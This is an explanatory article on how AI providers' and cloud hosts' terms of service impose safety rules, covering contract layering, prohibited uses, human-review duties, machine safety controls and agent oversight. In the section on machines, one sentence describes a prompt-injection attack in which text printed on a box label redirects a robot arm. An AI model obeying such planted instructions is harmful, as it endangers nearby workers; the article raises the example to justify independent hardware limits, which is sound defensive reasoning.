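# Safety obligations in cloud and API terms of service, and how far they govern AI

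## How access to AI models is sold and which documents bind the customer

Terms of service are a company's standard contract for an online product. The seller writes them and the buyer accepts them, usually with a click, though large buyers can sometimes negotiate their own version. Like other software sellers, companies that sell access to AI models use these contracts to set prices and assign ownership. They also use them to set safety rules, which cover forbidden uses, the precautions buyers must take, and when the seller may cut off access.

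The sale of access to an AI model involves up to four parties. The model provider develops the model and sets the terms for its use, as OpenAI does for its GPT models and Anthropic does for Claude. The cloud host rents out computing power and resells access to models on its platform, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do. Google is also a model provider, since it develops the Gemini models. The customer is the business or developer that signs the contract and builds on or uses the model. The end user is the person who uses the customer's product, usually without a direct contract with the model provider covering that use. For example, if a bank adds a Claude-based assistant to its app and runs it on Google's cloud, Anthropic is the model provider, Google is the cloud host, the bank is the customer, and the account holder who types in a question is the end user.

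The bank could also have bought the same model directly from Anthropic. Model providers sell direct access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies. The bank's software would send questions to Anthropic, and Anthropic would bill the bank for the usage. On the cloud route, the bank buys the model from the host that already stores its data and bills it monthly. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* name two such platforms that host Claude, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In April 2026, Google Cloud changed the name in its own terms from Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

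The two routes have started to overlap. Google Cloud offers Claude in a "Google managed" form and an "Anthropic managed" form, and the second gives the customer Anthropic's own platform features with login and billing through Google. OpenAI's models have also spread to more than one host. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the part of their contract that covered OpenAI's API stayed in force after the exclusivity ended. The two companies revised it on April 27, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models now appear in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a documentation page on how Google monitors for abuse.

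### How a contract is put together

The contract a customer accepts is made up of several documents. The main agreement covers payment, confidentiality, termination and disputes. Service-specific terms add rules for particular products, such as voice generation or fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data). A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, lists forbidden uses and sets conditions on others. A separate document usually covers personal data, and customers who buy through a sales team also have an order form with the price and quantity.

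Providers join these documents through incorporation by reference, in which a clause in the main agreement makes a separate document part of the contract. That document then binds the customer as if it were printed in full above the signature. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the usage policy, the service-specific terms, the data processing addendum and a list of the countries where Anthropic allows its products. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement also incorporates other documents by reference, including its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025). Most of these documents are web pages that the provider can edit, so a customer may later owe duties that had not been written when it signed. Under the same OpenAI agreement, any terms that a customer prints on its own purchase order are "null and void".

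Technical documentation can also bind the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, require customers to follow the developer documentation when using the API and to make sure their end users do too. The documentation also binds OpenAI, which warrants in the main agreement that its services will match it "in all material respects".

Some of these documents will conflict, so the contract needs an order of precedence. In its Services Agreement, OpenAI ranks the order form first, then the service-specific terms, then the main agreement, and its policies last. But OpenAI's definition of "policies" includes the service-specific terms, so they rank both second and fourth. In the 2026 text, OpenAI gives the service terms priority over the main agreement outright, which removes most of the doubt. This ranking omits the order form, so a customer that has negotiated a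 concession in an order form would do well to have the concession's priority stated explicitly.

The usage policy, where OpenAI keeps most of its prohibitions, ranks lowest in this order of precedence. If an order form permitted something that the usage policy forbids, the order form would prevail. A provider can therefore relax its public rules for one buyer without changing the published policy, which matters most for government customers.

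The order of precedence can also override terms that a customer has negotiated. Some businesses obtain a promise of "zero data retention", meaning that the provider keeps no record of what they send or receive. Anthropic reserves the right to designate certain models as "Covered Models", and for those it may retain the customer's inputs and outputs and review them for safety. It may do so despite an earlier promise about retention, because its service-specific terms take precedence over its main agreement. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last modified on July 30, 2026, similarly prevails over the rest of the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict about a model that Google labels "Advanced AI". A large customer's signed contract normally replaces Google's online terms, as Google Cloud (2026) states at the top of those terms, but for Advanced AI even that customer has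 to accept the addendum unless Google agrees otherwise in writing.

### One customer, two companies

A customer who uses a model through a cloud platform may owe duties to both the host and the model provider. Anthropic (2024) set out an early version of this arrangement in a contract dated March 19, 2024, which covered only Claude on Google's Vertex platform. The customer promised Anthropic that it would follow Anthropic's usage policy, Google's policies and its own agreements with Google. It paid Google at rates Anthropic published. If the customer broke the rules, Anthropic could require Google to suspend the customer's access. Anthropic could not see the prompts or answers and received only usage data, such as how much the customer used the model.

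That contract is no longer in force. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2025) had a general clause covering both Amazon's and Google's platforms, and the current version extends it to "Marketplace Services" of any kind. The customer must still obey the host's policies, pay the host at Anthropic's rates, and accept that Anthropic takes no responsibility for the host's platform. The host's choices can matter a good deal to the customer. For instance, Anthropic notes that the host sets the dates on which models retire on its platform, and that these can differ from the dates on Anthropic's own API.

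Anthropic still has no access by default to what customers do inside a host's platform, but Covered Models are now an exception. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and customers must turn on sharing of that data with Anthropic before they can use these models. Google also runs its own abuse monitoring, which it uses to check compliance with both its own terms and Anthropic's.

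A bank that runs one of these models on Google's platform therefore accepts at least eleven documents, before counting any technical manuals:

| Layer | From Google | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main agreement | Google Cloud terms, or a signed master agreement | Commercial Terms of Service |
| Product rules | Service Specific Terms | Service Specific Terms |
| Permitted use | Acceptable Use Policy; Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Usage Policy; Supported Regions Policy |
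| Personal data | Cloud Data Processing Addendum | Data Processing Addendum |
| Most capable models | Advanced AI Safety Addendum | Section F of the Service Specific Terms |

The person who accepts the addendum may well not be a lawyer. Google Cloud asks for consent once per project, in the web console, from any user whose account has a particular administrative permission. That user must confirm their authority to bind the organisation. Google advises companies that want tighter control to restrict who holds the permission.

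### Passing the rules down the chain

Contract law makes it hard to impose rules on people further along the chain. Under the doctrine of privity, a contract generally binds only the parties who made it, and only they can enforce it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is addressed to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including the end users of other companies' products that contain Claude. But the account holder using the bank's app accepted the bank's terms and probably never saw Anthropic's. If that person misuses the assistant, Anthropic's contractual claim is against the bank.

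Providers therefore make customers responsible for what their users do. OpenAI's customers promise that they will not break its restrictions and "will not permit End Users to" break them, and they take responsibility for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic's terms have become stricter. In the 2024 Vertex contract, Anthropic asked customers for "reasonable efforts" to keep their users within the policy, whereas its current Commercial Terms require both customers and their users to comply. On a plain reading, a bank that made reasonable efforts but failed to prevent a violation would breach the current terms, though it would not have breached this requirement in 2024. The practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests, because even in 2024 Anthropic could have a customer's access suspended over what a user did.

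A flow-down clause goes further by requiring the customer to impose the same terms on its own users or subcontractors, who are then bound by a contract with the customer. For its Prompt-to-Voice feature, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, OpenAI requires customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to leave OpenAI's markers of AI origin in place. Customers also "must require End Users to comply" with the same rules. Companies in the middle of the chain therefore pass on providers' terms in their own contracts. IPsoft, which sells business software with AI features, requires its customers to abide by the terms of the AI companies behind those features, including Google and Anthropic. IPsoft acknowledges that these terms may duplicate its own rules, but says it is obliged to give notice of them.

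Even with flow-down, the provider cannot enforce terms against the last party in the chain, which has a contract only with the party before it. Companies can solve this by naming a third-party beneficiary, an outsider with the right to enforce the contract. Microsoft does this for xAI's Grok models. Customers license Grok under their agreements with Microsoft, but xAI's acceptable use policy applies and xAI itself may enforce it. Google Cloud requires the same protection from resellers of Advanced AI. For customers not covered by Google's own online terms, the reseller must impose duties equivalent to those in the addendum and give Google rights it can enforce directly.

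OpenAI states in its agreement that there are no intended third-party beneficiaries, so a member of the public harmed by a customer's breach of the usage policy cannot sue on the contract. That person may still have a claim under another branch of law, such as negligence.

Two further terms decide who pays when something goes wrong. An indemnity is a promise by one party to defend the other against certain claims by outsiders and pay the resulting costs. If a newspaper sued the bank because the assistant had reproduced its articles, an indemnity could oblige the model provider to run the defence and pay any award. A customer may also have to indemnify the provider against claims over the customer's own app.

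A liability cap limits what one party can owe the other. OpenAI and Anthropic both set the general limit at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, with exceptions that include indemnities. If the bank had paid $40,000 in that time and a breach by the provider cost it $2 million, it could ordinarily recover at most $40,000. Anthropic's service-specific terms lower the cap for products still in testing to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less, so the bank's limit for those products would be $1,000.

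### What counts as governance

Governance often means any set of written rules, but a stricter meaning is more useful for judging these contracts. Restaurant hygiene is a familiar example of governance in the stricter sense. The hygiene code applies to every kitchen that serves the public. Inspectors visit, so a dirty kitchen may be caught, and a bad inspection can lead to a fine or closure. Courts and elected officials can make the authority that writes the code explain or change a rule.

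Each of these features supplies a test for contract terms. The first is reach, meaning whether the rules bind the people whose conduct matters, including an end user three contracts away from the company that wrote the rules. The second is detection, which depends on what the provider and the host can see of a customer's traffic and whether they look. The third is sanction, meaning what happens to a customer after a breach, and how reliably. The fourth is accountability. A model provider writes its own usage policy and decides when to enforce it, so a court, a regulator, or customers with enough bargaining power must be able to hold it to account.

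## Uses that the terms forbid

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer from using a model for a certain purpose or to produce a certain kind of content. Usage policies consist largely of these restrictions. If the bank used its Claude-based assistant to write fake reviews of a competitor, it would violate one of them, and Anthropic could cut off the bank's access.

A use restriction is a promise by the customer and is separate from the refusals that a developer builds into a model. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) separates "policy-level restrictions" on commercial users from "model-level safeguards" that make the model less likely to facilitate serious harm. Safeguards often block uses that the terms allow or miss uses that they forbid. Anthropic accepts that a user who runs into a block has not necessarily broken the rules. A model may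 also sort a spreadsheet of names and addresses for a customer who is stalking the people on it, because nothing in the request reveals the stalking.

Developers also publish model cards, which describe what a model is for and often advise against certain "out-of-scope" uses. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences and terms of service rarely refer to them. For example, Microsoft listed production use without evaluation as out of scope for its small Phi-2 model, but it released the model under the MIT licence, which restricts no uses, so a company that ignored the advice would not have breached the licence.

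### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman, a researcher at Stanford, collected the usage policies of 30 AI developers as they stood in April 2024. Twelve of the developers released the weights of their main models openly. He listed every distinct use that the policies prohibited, which gave him 127 categories. He then recorded which categories each developer explicitly named, counting a match only if the wording was nearly identical.

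Anthropic named 69 of the 127 uses, more than any other developer. OpenAI and Cohere named 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named six. Misinformation and harassment were the most common subjects, each named in 26 policies, followed by privacy, discrimination and harm to children, each named in 21. Only nine developers named political content, and seven named weapons. Some restrictions, such as bans on building a competing service, protected the developer's business. Others came from governments, such as Baidu's and DeepSeek's bans on content "subverting state power", which followed Chinese regulatory guidance.

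More developers named misinformation in their policies than child sexual abuse material. Klyman suggests this is because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. That may be true, but all 30 policies prohibited illegal content in general, which already covers child sexual abuse material, so developers had less need to name it.

He also measured how similar two developers' policies were by the share of the 127 categories that both policies named or both left out. Anthropic's score was below 0.6 with Amazon and with each of the other developers whose models Amazon distributed, so its policy differed from each of theirs on more than 50 categories.

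The policies probably differed less in substance than that. Two developers who banned the same thing in different words could end up in different categories. The measure also makes short policies look alike, because it counts two policies as agreeing when neither mentions a use. And the number of bans is a poor guide to how strict a policy is, as Klyman acknowledges, because one general clause on illegal conduct can cover dozens of specific offences.

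### Weapons

Anthropic published a new usage policy on October 8, 2026, effective November 12, and OpenAI announced changes to its policies on October 21, effective November 20. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German article for product teams, Cornelißen (2026) argues that clarifications still matter because a company's clients or its own lawyers can now hold it to the explicit wording.

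The weapons clause is a good example. Anthropic's earlier text, archived by the tracking site ConductAtlas, already prohibited designing "weaponization and delivery processes". The new text adds software and components for operating weapons, including targeting and fire control, and it explicitly mentions mounting weapons on drones, vehicles or any other unmanned platform. A firm that wrote only the image-recognition code for an armed drone might once have argued that it was not developing a weapon, but it can no longer make that argument under the new text.

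One line in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", covering conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. On procurement, this is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which prohibits buying conventional weapons only if the purchase is illegal or evades controls such as export licensing. A police department that asked a model to compare pistol suppliers would seem to break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's.

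A provider that bans weapons work may still accept weapons companies as customers. Anthropic now says it does not categorically prohibit use by any industry, so a missile manufacturer could use Claude for payroll but not for guidance software.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct does not mention weapons, but it prohibits using the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, this rules out work on any rifle, but it also rules out much ordinary business, since even an accurate credit report can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage. Microsoft has to decide which uses break the rule, and customers that it deems in violation may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion".

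Klyman found in 2024 that Amazon explicitly restricted weapons-related content and Google did not. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does prohibit content that facilitates terrorism, violent extremism or violations of the law. Google last modified the policy in December 2024, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was introducing no new policies, so Klyman's finding probably still holds. TweakTown reports in *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons* that Google has also dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That pledge covered Google's own conduct and placed no obligations on customers.

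### Surveillance and policing

OpenAI now restricts police use of its services mainly by requiring permission. Its *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in law enforcement and other sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 policy also prohibits any use for law enforcement "without our review and approval". OpenAI says customers may "never" use its services for some other purposes, including identifying people in public spaces by real-time biometrics and using only someone's personal traits or a profile to predict whether they will commit a crime.

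Anthropic instead prohibits particular activities. Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or charge. They may not track people without consent, which in the 2026 text includes "analysis of previously collected data". Its examples include predictive policing, facial recognition and monitoring in police investigations. Building tools for these purposes is also a breach, even if a software vendor leaves the surveillance to its clients. Police may still use Claude for legal research.

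Microsoft's code of conduct prohibits facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. This rule does not cover federal agencies or foreign police forces. The code also prohibits police anywhere from running real-time facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings.

Amazon and Google use much more general wording. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), prohibits "unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification". Google, as quoted by Klyman (2024), prohibits "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". The difference matters for police with a warrant, who may track a suspect lawfully but will almost never have the suspect's consent.

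### Elections and deceptive campaigns

Anthropic has relaxed its election rules twice. In 2024, Klyman counted it among the nine developers that banned political content such as campaigning and lobbying. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, which explained the 2025 version, users had complained that this blanket ban interfered with policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters.

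The November 2026 version also drops the general ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", a rule quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Anthropic wanted to allow legitimate civic work such as translating voting instructions, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026). The remaining election rules cover false information, fabricated endorsements, automated calls that hide their artificial origin, voter suppression and interference with voting or counting.

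Suppose a campaign wants to send letters to 50,000 voters, each written around the issue that voter cares about most. Anthropic's previous policy prohibited this, but the new one appears to allow it if the letters are truthful and do not hide who is paying for them. OpenAI still prohibits it under its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, which ban producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Amazon and Google had no ban on campaigning when Klyman compared the policies, although Amazon's current policy prohibits "intentional disinformation or deception".

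Microsoft has an unusual rule that customers may not simulate a politician's voice or image, even with the politician's consent. A candidate who speaks no Spanish therefore could not use Microsoft's speech service to deliver her speech in Spanish in her own voice.

When Anthropic loosened its election rules, it also added a section on deceptive campaigns, commercial as well as political. The section prohibits fake accounts, fake media outlets and hidden sponsorship. It also prohibits distributing content through a network of seemingly independent websites to hide their common source, and filling the web with such material to influence search engines or AI systems. A mattress company could break these rules by setting up a dozen "independent" review sites that all recommend its mattresses, so that chatbots repeat the recommendation. The section also prohibits building or selling tools for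 such a network.

It is debatable how much of this is new. Anthropic says its policy already prohibited networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but in rules scattered across several sections. Rijo, who writes for the marketing trade, presents the clause on search engines and AI answers as a new ban. Either way, the policy now describes the product of any marketing agency that sells such networks.

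Violations of the election rules seem to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found violating requests in about one in 50,000. Its political usage figures come from Anthropic's consumer app, so they may not reflect use by businesses that build campaign tools on the API. A rate per conversation also understates the reach of an organised operation, which may need only a few conversations to produce material for thousands of fake accounts.

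### Cyber operations

Security testing and criminal hacking use many of the same techniques. A bank, for example, may hire specialists to break into its own network to find weaknesses before a thief does. Anthropic distinguishes the two by whether the system's owner agreed. It prohibits discovering or exploiting vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner", but exempts work on a user's own systems, work with the owner's permission, and work within a bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws.

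OpenAI prohibits the "compromise, or breach of another's system", including "malicious or abusive cyber activity", but its usage policy does not specify whether the owner's permission matters. Microsoft bans content that helps anyone carry out unlawful "active attacks or malware campaigns" that cause technical damage. Google prohibits phishing and malware by name. Amazon's AI policy supplements its general acceptable use policy. Every policy in Klyman's sample prohibited illegal content, so Amazon's and Google's customers could not have relied on any gap in the cyber rules to commit a crime.

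The differences matter more for work that is well meant but uninvited. Suppose a researcher uses a model to look for known flaws in a hospital's website and privately reports what she finds. She would break Anthropic's rule, which bans discovering a vulnerability as well as exploiting it. She would probably not break Microsoft's code, since few people would call a careful scan an active attack. Whether she breaks OpenAI's terms depends largely on whether uninvited scanning is "abusive". If the hospital gave permission, her work would comply with Anthropic's rule, but the model's filters might still block it unless she obtained verified access.

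### A location search for the police

Policing produces harder cases, because a use can be lawful and still break a provider's rules. Suppose a small company sells search software to a city police force. The police have a warrant for six months of phone location records, but none of the phone owners has consented. Detectives want to ask in plain English which phones were near three burglaries and where their owners went afterwards, and the company needs a language model to run the searches and summarise the results.

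| Policy | Deciding words | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "analysis of previously collected data", without consent | Breach, even with a warrant |
| OpenAI | "without our review and approval" | Breach unless OpenAI approves |
| Microsoft | "persistent tracking", without valid consent | Unclear for one search; breach if the police keep following someone |
| AWS | "unlawful tracking" | No breach if the warrant makes the search lawful |
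| Google, as quoted by Klyman | "tracking or monitoring people without their consent" | Probably a breach, if searching old records counts as tracking |

Anthropic's answer is the clearest. Cornelißen lists location services among the products the new wording affects, and he reads the wording as treating later analysis of stored records the same way as live tracking. The software might also break the rule against suggesting whom to investigate.

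The company could redesign its product to show only the number of burglaries in each district. Anthropic permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, except for purposes it prohibits elsewhere, such as predictive policing. A map of last year's burglaries is presumably acceptable. If the police use the map to plan next week's patrols, whether that is allowed depends on what "predictive policing" means, and Anthropic does not define it. Before the 2025 version, the policy listed exceptions for police back-office tools and analytical applications. Anthropic removed the list because it had sometimes confused readers. It said that this did not change what was allowed, but the company can no longer cite the list in its defence.

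OpenAI decides on exceptions case by case. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, so two companies with identical software could get different answers. The company seeking the exception would also want any approval to cover a separate rule against monitoring people's private information without their authorisation.

The company might argue that Microsoft's rule on tracking has an implied exception for the police. This argument is weak, because Microsoft wrote an express exception for law enforcement into a nearby rule on inferring sensitive information about people, but not into this one. The better argument is that one search through old records is neither "persistent" nor "ongoing".

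Even if the company chooses a model that permits the search, displaying the results on Google Maps may violate a separate policy. Google prohibits Maps Platform customers from combining its data with personal information to derive more personal information without the user's consent.

Providers have a reasonable case for broad wording, since they cannot foresee every misuse. Klyman notes that catch-all clauses let a policy cover unlisted risks. But the location company has to invest in its product before it knows how a provider will read the clause. The safest course is to describe the exact use to the provider and get an answer in writing before building anything.

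### When a host and a provider both have rules

A customer who buys Claude through Amazon may in practice do only what neither Amazon nor Anthropic prohibits. Amazon's policy applies to the third-party models on its platform, and Anthropic's policy applies to Claude there as well. The location company therefore could not run its search by buying Claude through Amazon, because Anthropic's policy forbids the search even though Amazon's wording allows it. An order of precedence between the policies would not normally change this, because they do not conflict: the company can obey both by not running the search.

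A cloud host's rules are sometimes stricter than the model developer's. According to the licensing specialists at SAMexpert, Microsoft extended its Code of Conduct in June 2026 to every model that customers deploy through Foundry, its platform for AI models. Anthropic prohibits emotion recognition except for medical purposes, while Microsoft's April 2025 code prohibits inferring emotional states from facial expressions and has no medical exception. Under those terms, a hospital that wanted Claude to read signs of distress in patients' faces could build the tool with direct access to Claude, subject to Anthropic's other rules, but not through Foundry.

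A waiver from one company does not bind the other. If OpenAI approved a facial recognition project for a US city's police, the city would still need Microsoft to lift its own ban before running it on Microsoft's platform.

Customers of software vendors can face even more policies at once. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) lists on one page the outside terms that apply to Optro's AI features, with links to policies from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. To find out whether Optro's software permits an unusual use, a customer may have to check how several companies define the same activity.

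Hosts face a similar problem when they enforce the rules. Klyman saw two ways for a host to handle many developers' policies. It could build separate checks for each developer, or write one policy that took the strictest rule on every subject, which would subject the most lenient developer's customers to everyone else's bans. In 2024 he found little evidence that hosts were using the available tools to enforce developers' policies. Google monitors Claude customers on Anthropic's behalf, which suggests that this has begun to change.

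## Safeguards that customers must put in place

Besides banning some uses, usage policies and service terms require customers to set up safeguards, such as a human review or a notice that AI was involved. The bank can comply with the ban on fake reviews by never asking its assistant to write one, but it has to act to meet these requirements. They are often conditions on a permitted use. For example, a customer may use the model for lending or hiring only if it takes the listed precautions.

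It is harder for providers to detect that a customer has failed to do something the terms require than that it has done something they prohibit. A filter may catch a request for malware in the customer's traffic. But if a loan officer approves a model's recommendation without reading it, the traffic looks the same as if she had studied it carefully.

Some duties to act are written as prohibitions. Microsoft forbids customers from making decisions "without appropriate human oversight" in applications that may have a consequential impact on someone's job prospects, finances or rights. A customer that wants to make such decisions must therefore provide the oversight.

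### Anthropic's high-risk areas

In its 2026 usage policy, Anthropic imposes duties on anyone who uses Claude to make a recommendation in one of eleven areas:

| Area | Examples of recommendations covered |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights or a specific case; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis; changes to treatment; interpreting someone's symptoms or test results |
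| Finance | Personal advice on particular investments; personal tax advice and tax returns |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or pricing a loan; credit scores used for this |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim; cancelling cover |
| Housing | Ranking or refusing rental applications; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening, ranking or rejecting applicants; pay, shifts, promotion, discipline, dismissal |
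| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams, except multiple choice; professional licences |
| Healthcare access | Waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for benefits or essential services, and the amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil or administrative cases; immigration and asylum status |

The list omits decisions to arrest, charge or sentence someone because Anthropic prohibits that use altogether. The rules also don't cover general information. No lawyer has to be involved when Claude explains how bankruptcy works, but a qualified person must review any advice to a particular debtor about whether to file. The rules also exempt internal drafts and summaries that are not the final recommendation, and cases where the model applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual.

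In the eleven areas, the customer must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The customer must also clearly tell the person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, that AI produced the recommendation, but does not have to name Claude or Anthropic.

A reviewer is qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate output in the relevant field, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. An experienced recruiter would usually qualify to review a shortlist of job candidates without a certificate, but someone reviewing a diagnosis would normally need to be a doctor.

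Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", but it requires the reviewer to have the authority to change the recommendation and makes that person responsible for the accuracy of the result. A junior clerk who can only press "approve" therefore does not qualify, however carefully he reads. A senior underwriter who has full authority but approves 300 files an hour, or one every 12 seconds, is a harder case, because the policy sets no minimum review time and does not specify what she must look at. Few people would call her review meaningful, but Anthropic would have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the word to argue that it isn't.

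Customers can skip the review for four kinds of decisions that are "wholly favorable" to the individual: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. An insurer could let Claude approve a $900 claim in full without a reviewer, but if Claude recommended paying $800, a person would have to review it. The exception removes only the review, so the insurer apparently still has to tell the claimant about the AI.

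The exception does not cover loans, tenancies or jobs. Anthropic gives no reason, but a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it, and offering one applicant a job usually means rejecting others.

### What changed from the 2025 version

Anthropic has required some form of human review for years. Its *Updating our usage policy*, from May 2024, included integrations that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance among high-risk uses. In an older archived policy, Anthropic also required businesses to disclose that they were using its services specifically, which is more than it requires now.

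The version of Anthropic's high-risk use case requirements in force from September 2025 had seven broad categories. ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* preserves the main clause. Under that clause, a qualified professional had to review advice and subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", and customers had to disclose the use of AI if they presented outputs directly to those people. When Anthropic announced that version, it said the requirements were for consumer-facing outputs, "not for business to business interactions".

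Suppose a software vendor used Claude to rank prospective tenants and sold the rankings to landlords. The tenants never saw the output, so the vendor had no duty under the 2025 text to tell them about the AI. It was less clear whether someone had to review the rankings. They directly affected individuals, but the vendor could argue that it sold only to businesses and that Anthropic had said the rules did not apply to such sales.

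The 2026 text has no exemption for sales between businesses. It applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, and the person the decision is about must be told about the AI even if they never see its output. The vendor's tenants are now entitled to both safeguards.

Cornelißen reports Anthropic's position that the duties have not changed and that the policy now simply specifies when they apply. This describes the duties fairly, since the policy already included review and disclosure. But a vendor that relied on the 2025 announcement now has to do things it had reason to think it could leave out.

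Other parts of the rules have become narrower. As Rijo points out, automatically generated content for publication is no longer on the high-risk list, so these rules don't require a news site to have an editor review match reports written by Claude. The reviewer also no longer has to be a "professional" and needs only suitable training or experience.

### Machines that can injure people

The 2026 policy adds rules for hardware that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval. The rules cover machines that move where people may be, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems such as fire suppression, or run industrial processes whose faults could hurt people.

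Nobody can review each movement of a machine in advance, so Anthropic requires different controls. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Operating limits that keep it safe, such as those on speed, force, temperature or dose, must work independently of the model's outputs.

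A warehouse might use a robot arm to lift boxes beside workers, with a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second. If the limit exists only as an instruction to Claude, the warehouse is in breach, because Claude might make a mistake, or someone might print a malicious instruction on a box label for the arm's camera to read (an attack known as prompt injection). If the motor controller caps the speed, the arm stays within the limit whatever Claude outputs. The option to hold a safe state also helps here, since an arm that loses its connection while carrying a heavy box should keep its grip.

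A machinist who checks a cutting path before the machine runs it does not need these controls, and neither does a household device that can cause discomfort at worst. The machine rules are much easier to verify than a "meaningful" review, because an engineer can unplug the network cable and see whether the arm stops.

### Testing, security and disclosure

Microsoft's code of conduct requires customers to test every application they build with its AI services "thoroughly, continuously", whether it suggests recipes or screens mortgage applicants. Customers must also use strong user authentication and protect the permissions that control access to the model. Without these protections, a thief with a stolen password could run the model under the customer's name. Anthropic's high-risk rules do not require customers to test their products or secure access to them.

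Microsoft also requires customers to detect fraudulent accounts, control inputs and outputs to prevent misuse, give users a way to report problems, and respond reasonably to reports. The code leaves much to the customer's judgement, with words like "appropriate" and "reasonable", and Microsoft asks customers to follow it "in good faith". Customers also have a financial reason to take some precautions, because Microsoft makes its copyright protection conditional on certain mitigations.

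Microsoft's requirements for synthetic voices are far more specific. A customer whose app lets members of the public create a voice model must generate a new script for each person to read aloud in the app, and must block recordings made earlier. Each person also records a statement written by Microsoft, so the system can check that the voice matches the one reading the script. These steps make it difficult to clone someone's voice from an old interview. They also leave much less room for argument than "appropriate oversight", because it is clear whether an app accepts old recordings.

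Amazon's responsible AI policy falls between the two. Like Anthropic, Amazon sets duties for customers making decisions with serious consequences for people, including hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. These customers must evaluate the risks and put in place human oversight, testing and other safeguards suited to the use. Amazon does not specify who should provide the oversight, but customers agree to give it information about their uses and compliance if it asks.

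Several of the duties OpenAI imposes on customers apply to particular products. Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and may not rely "primarily or solely" on its output when making decisions about a patient. This is stricter than Anthropic's review requirement, which a doctor satisfies by checking Claude's diagnosis, finding it convincing and adopting it. A doctor who did the same with ChatGPT for Healthcare and had no other basis for the diagnosis would break OpenAI's terms.

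The most common duty is to disclose the use of AI. Microsoft requires disclosure wherever users might mistake AI output for a person's work. Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot to identify itself as AI, at the start of each session or in the interface, even for simple uses such as answering questions about opening hours.

### Agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps on its own, for example by operating a web browser or sending emails. Anthropic makes customers responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with its usage policy, including when those agents act through connected systems. Cornelißen notes that a customer cannot excuse a violation by saying that the agent acted on its own.

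A clause in OpenAI's terms makes users responsible for the actions of "dots and related agentic features", which act on their behalf. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. If an agent orders 40 printers instead of four, the user is responsible for the purchase and must promptly raise the error with the bank or payment provider. The clause covers OpenAI's own features, but customers who build agents through the API are also responsible for all activity under their accounts.

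Microsoft adds engineering requirements for systems that act with little or no human intervention. People must be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies and step in, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions. The customer must also document what the system can do on its own and where its limits are.

These clauses call for supervision of a product that people buy largely so that they don't have to supervise it. In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry quotes Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge. Khater argues that providers designed their disclaimers for software whose "operator controls what comes out", and that this logic fails for agents because nobody reviews each step.

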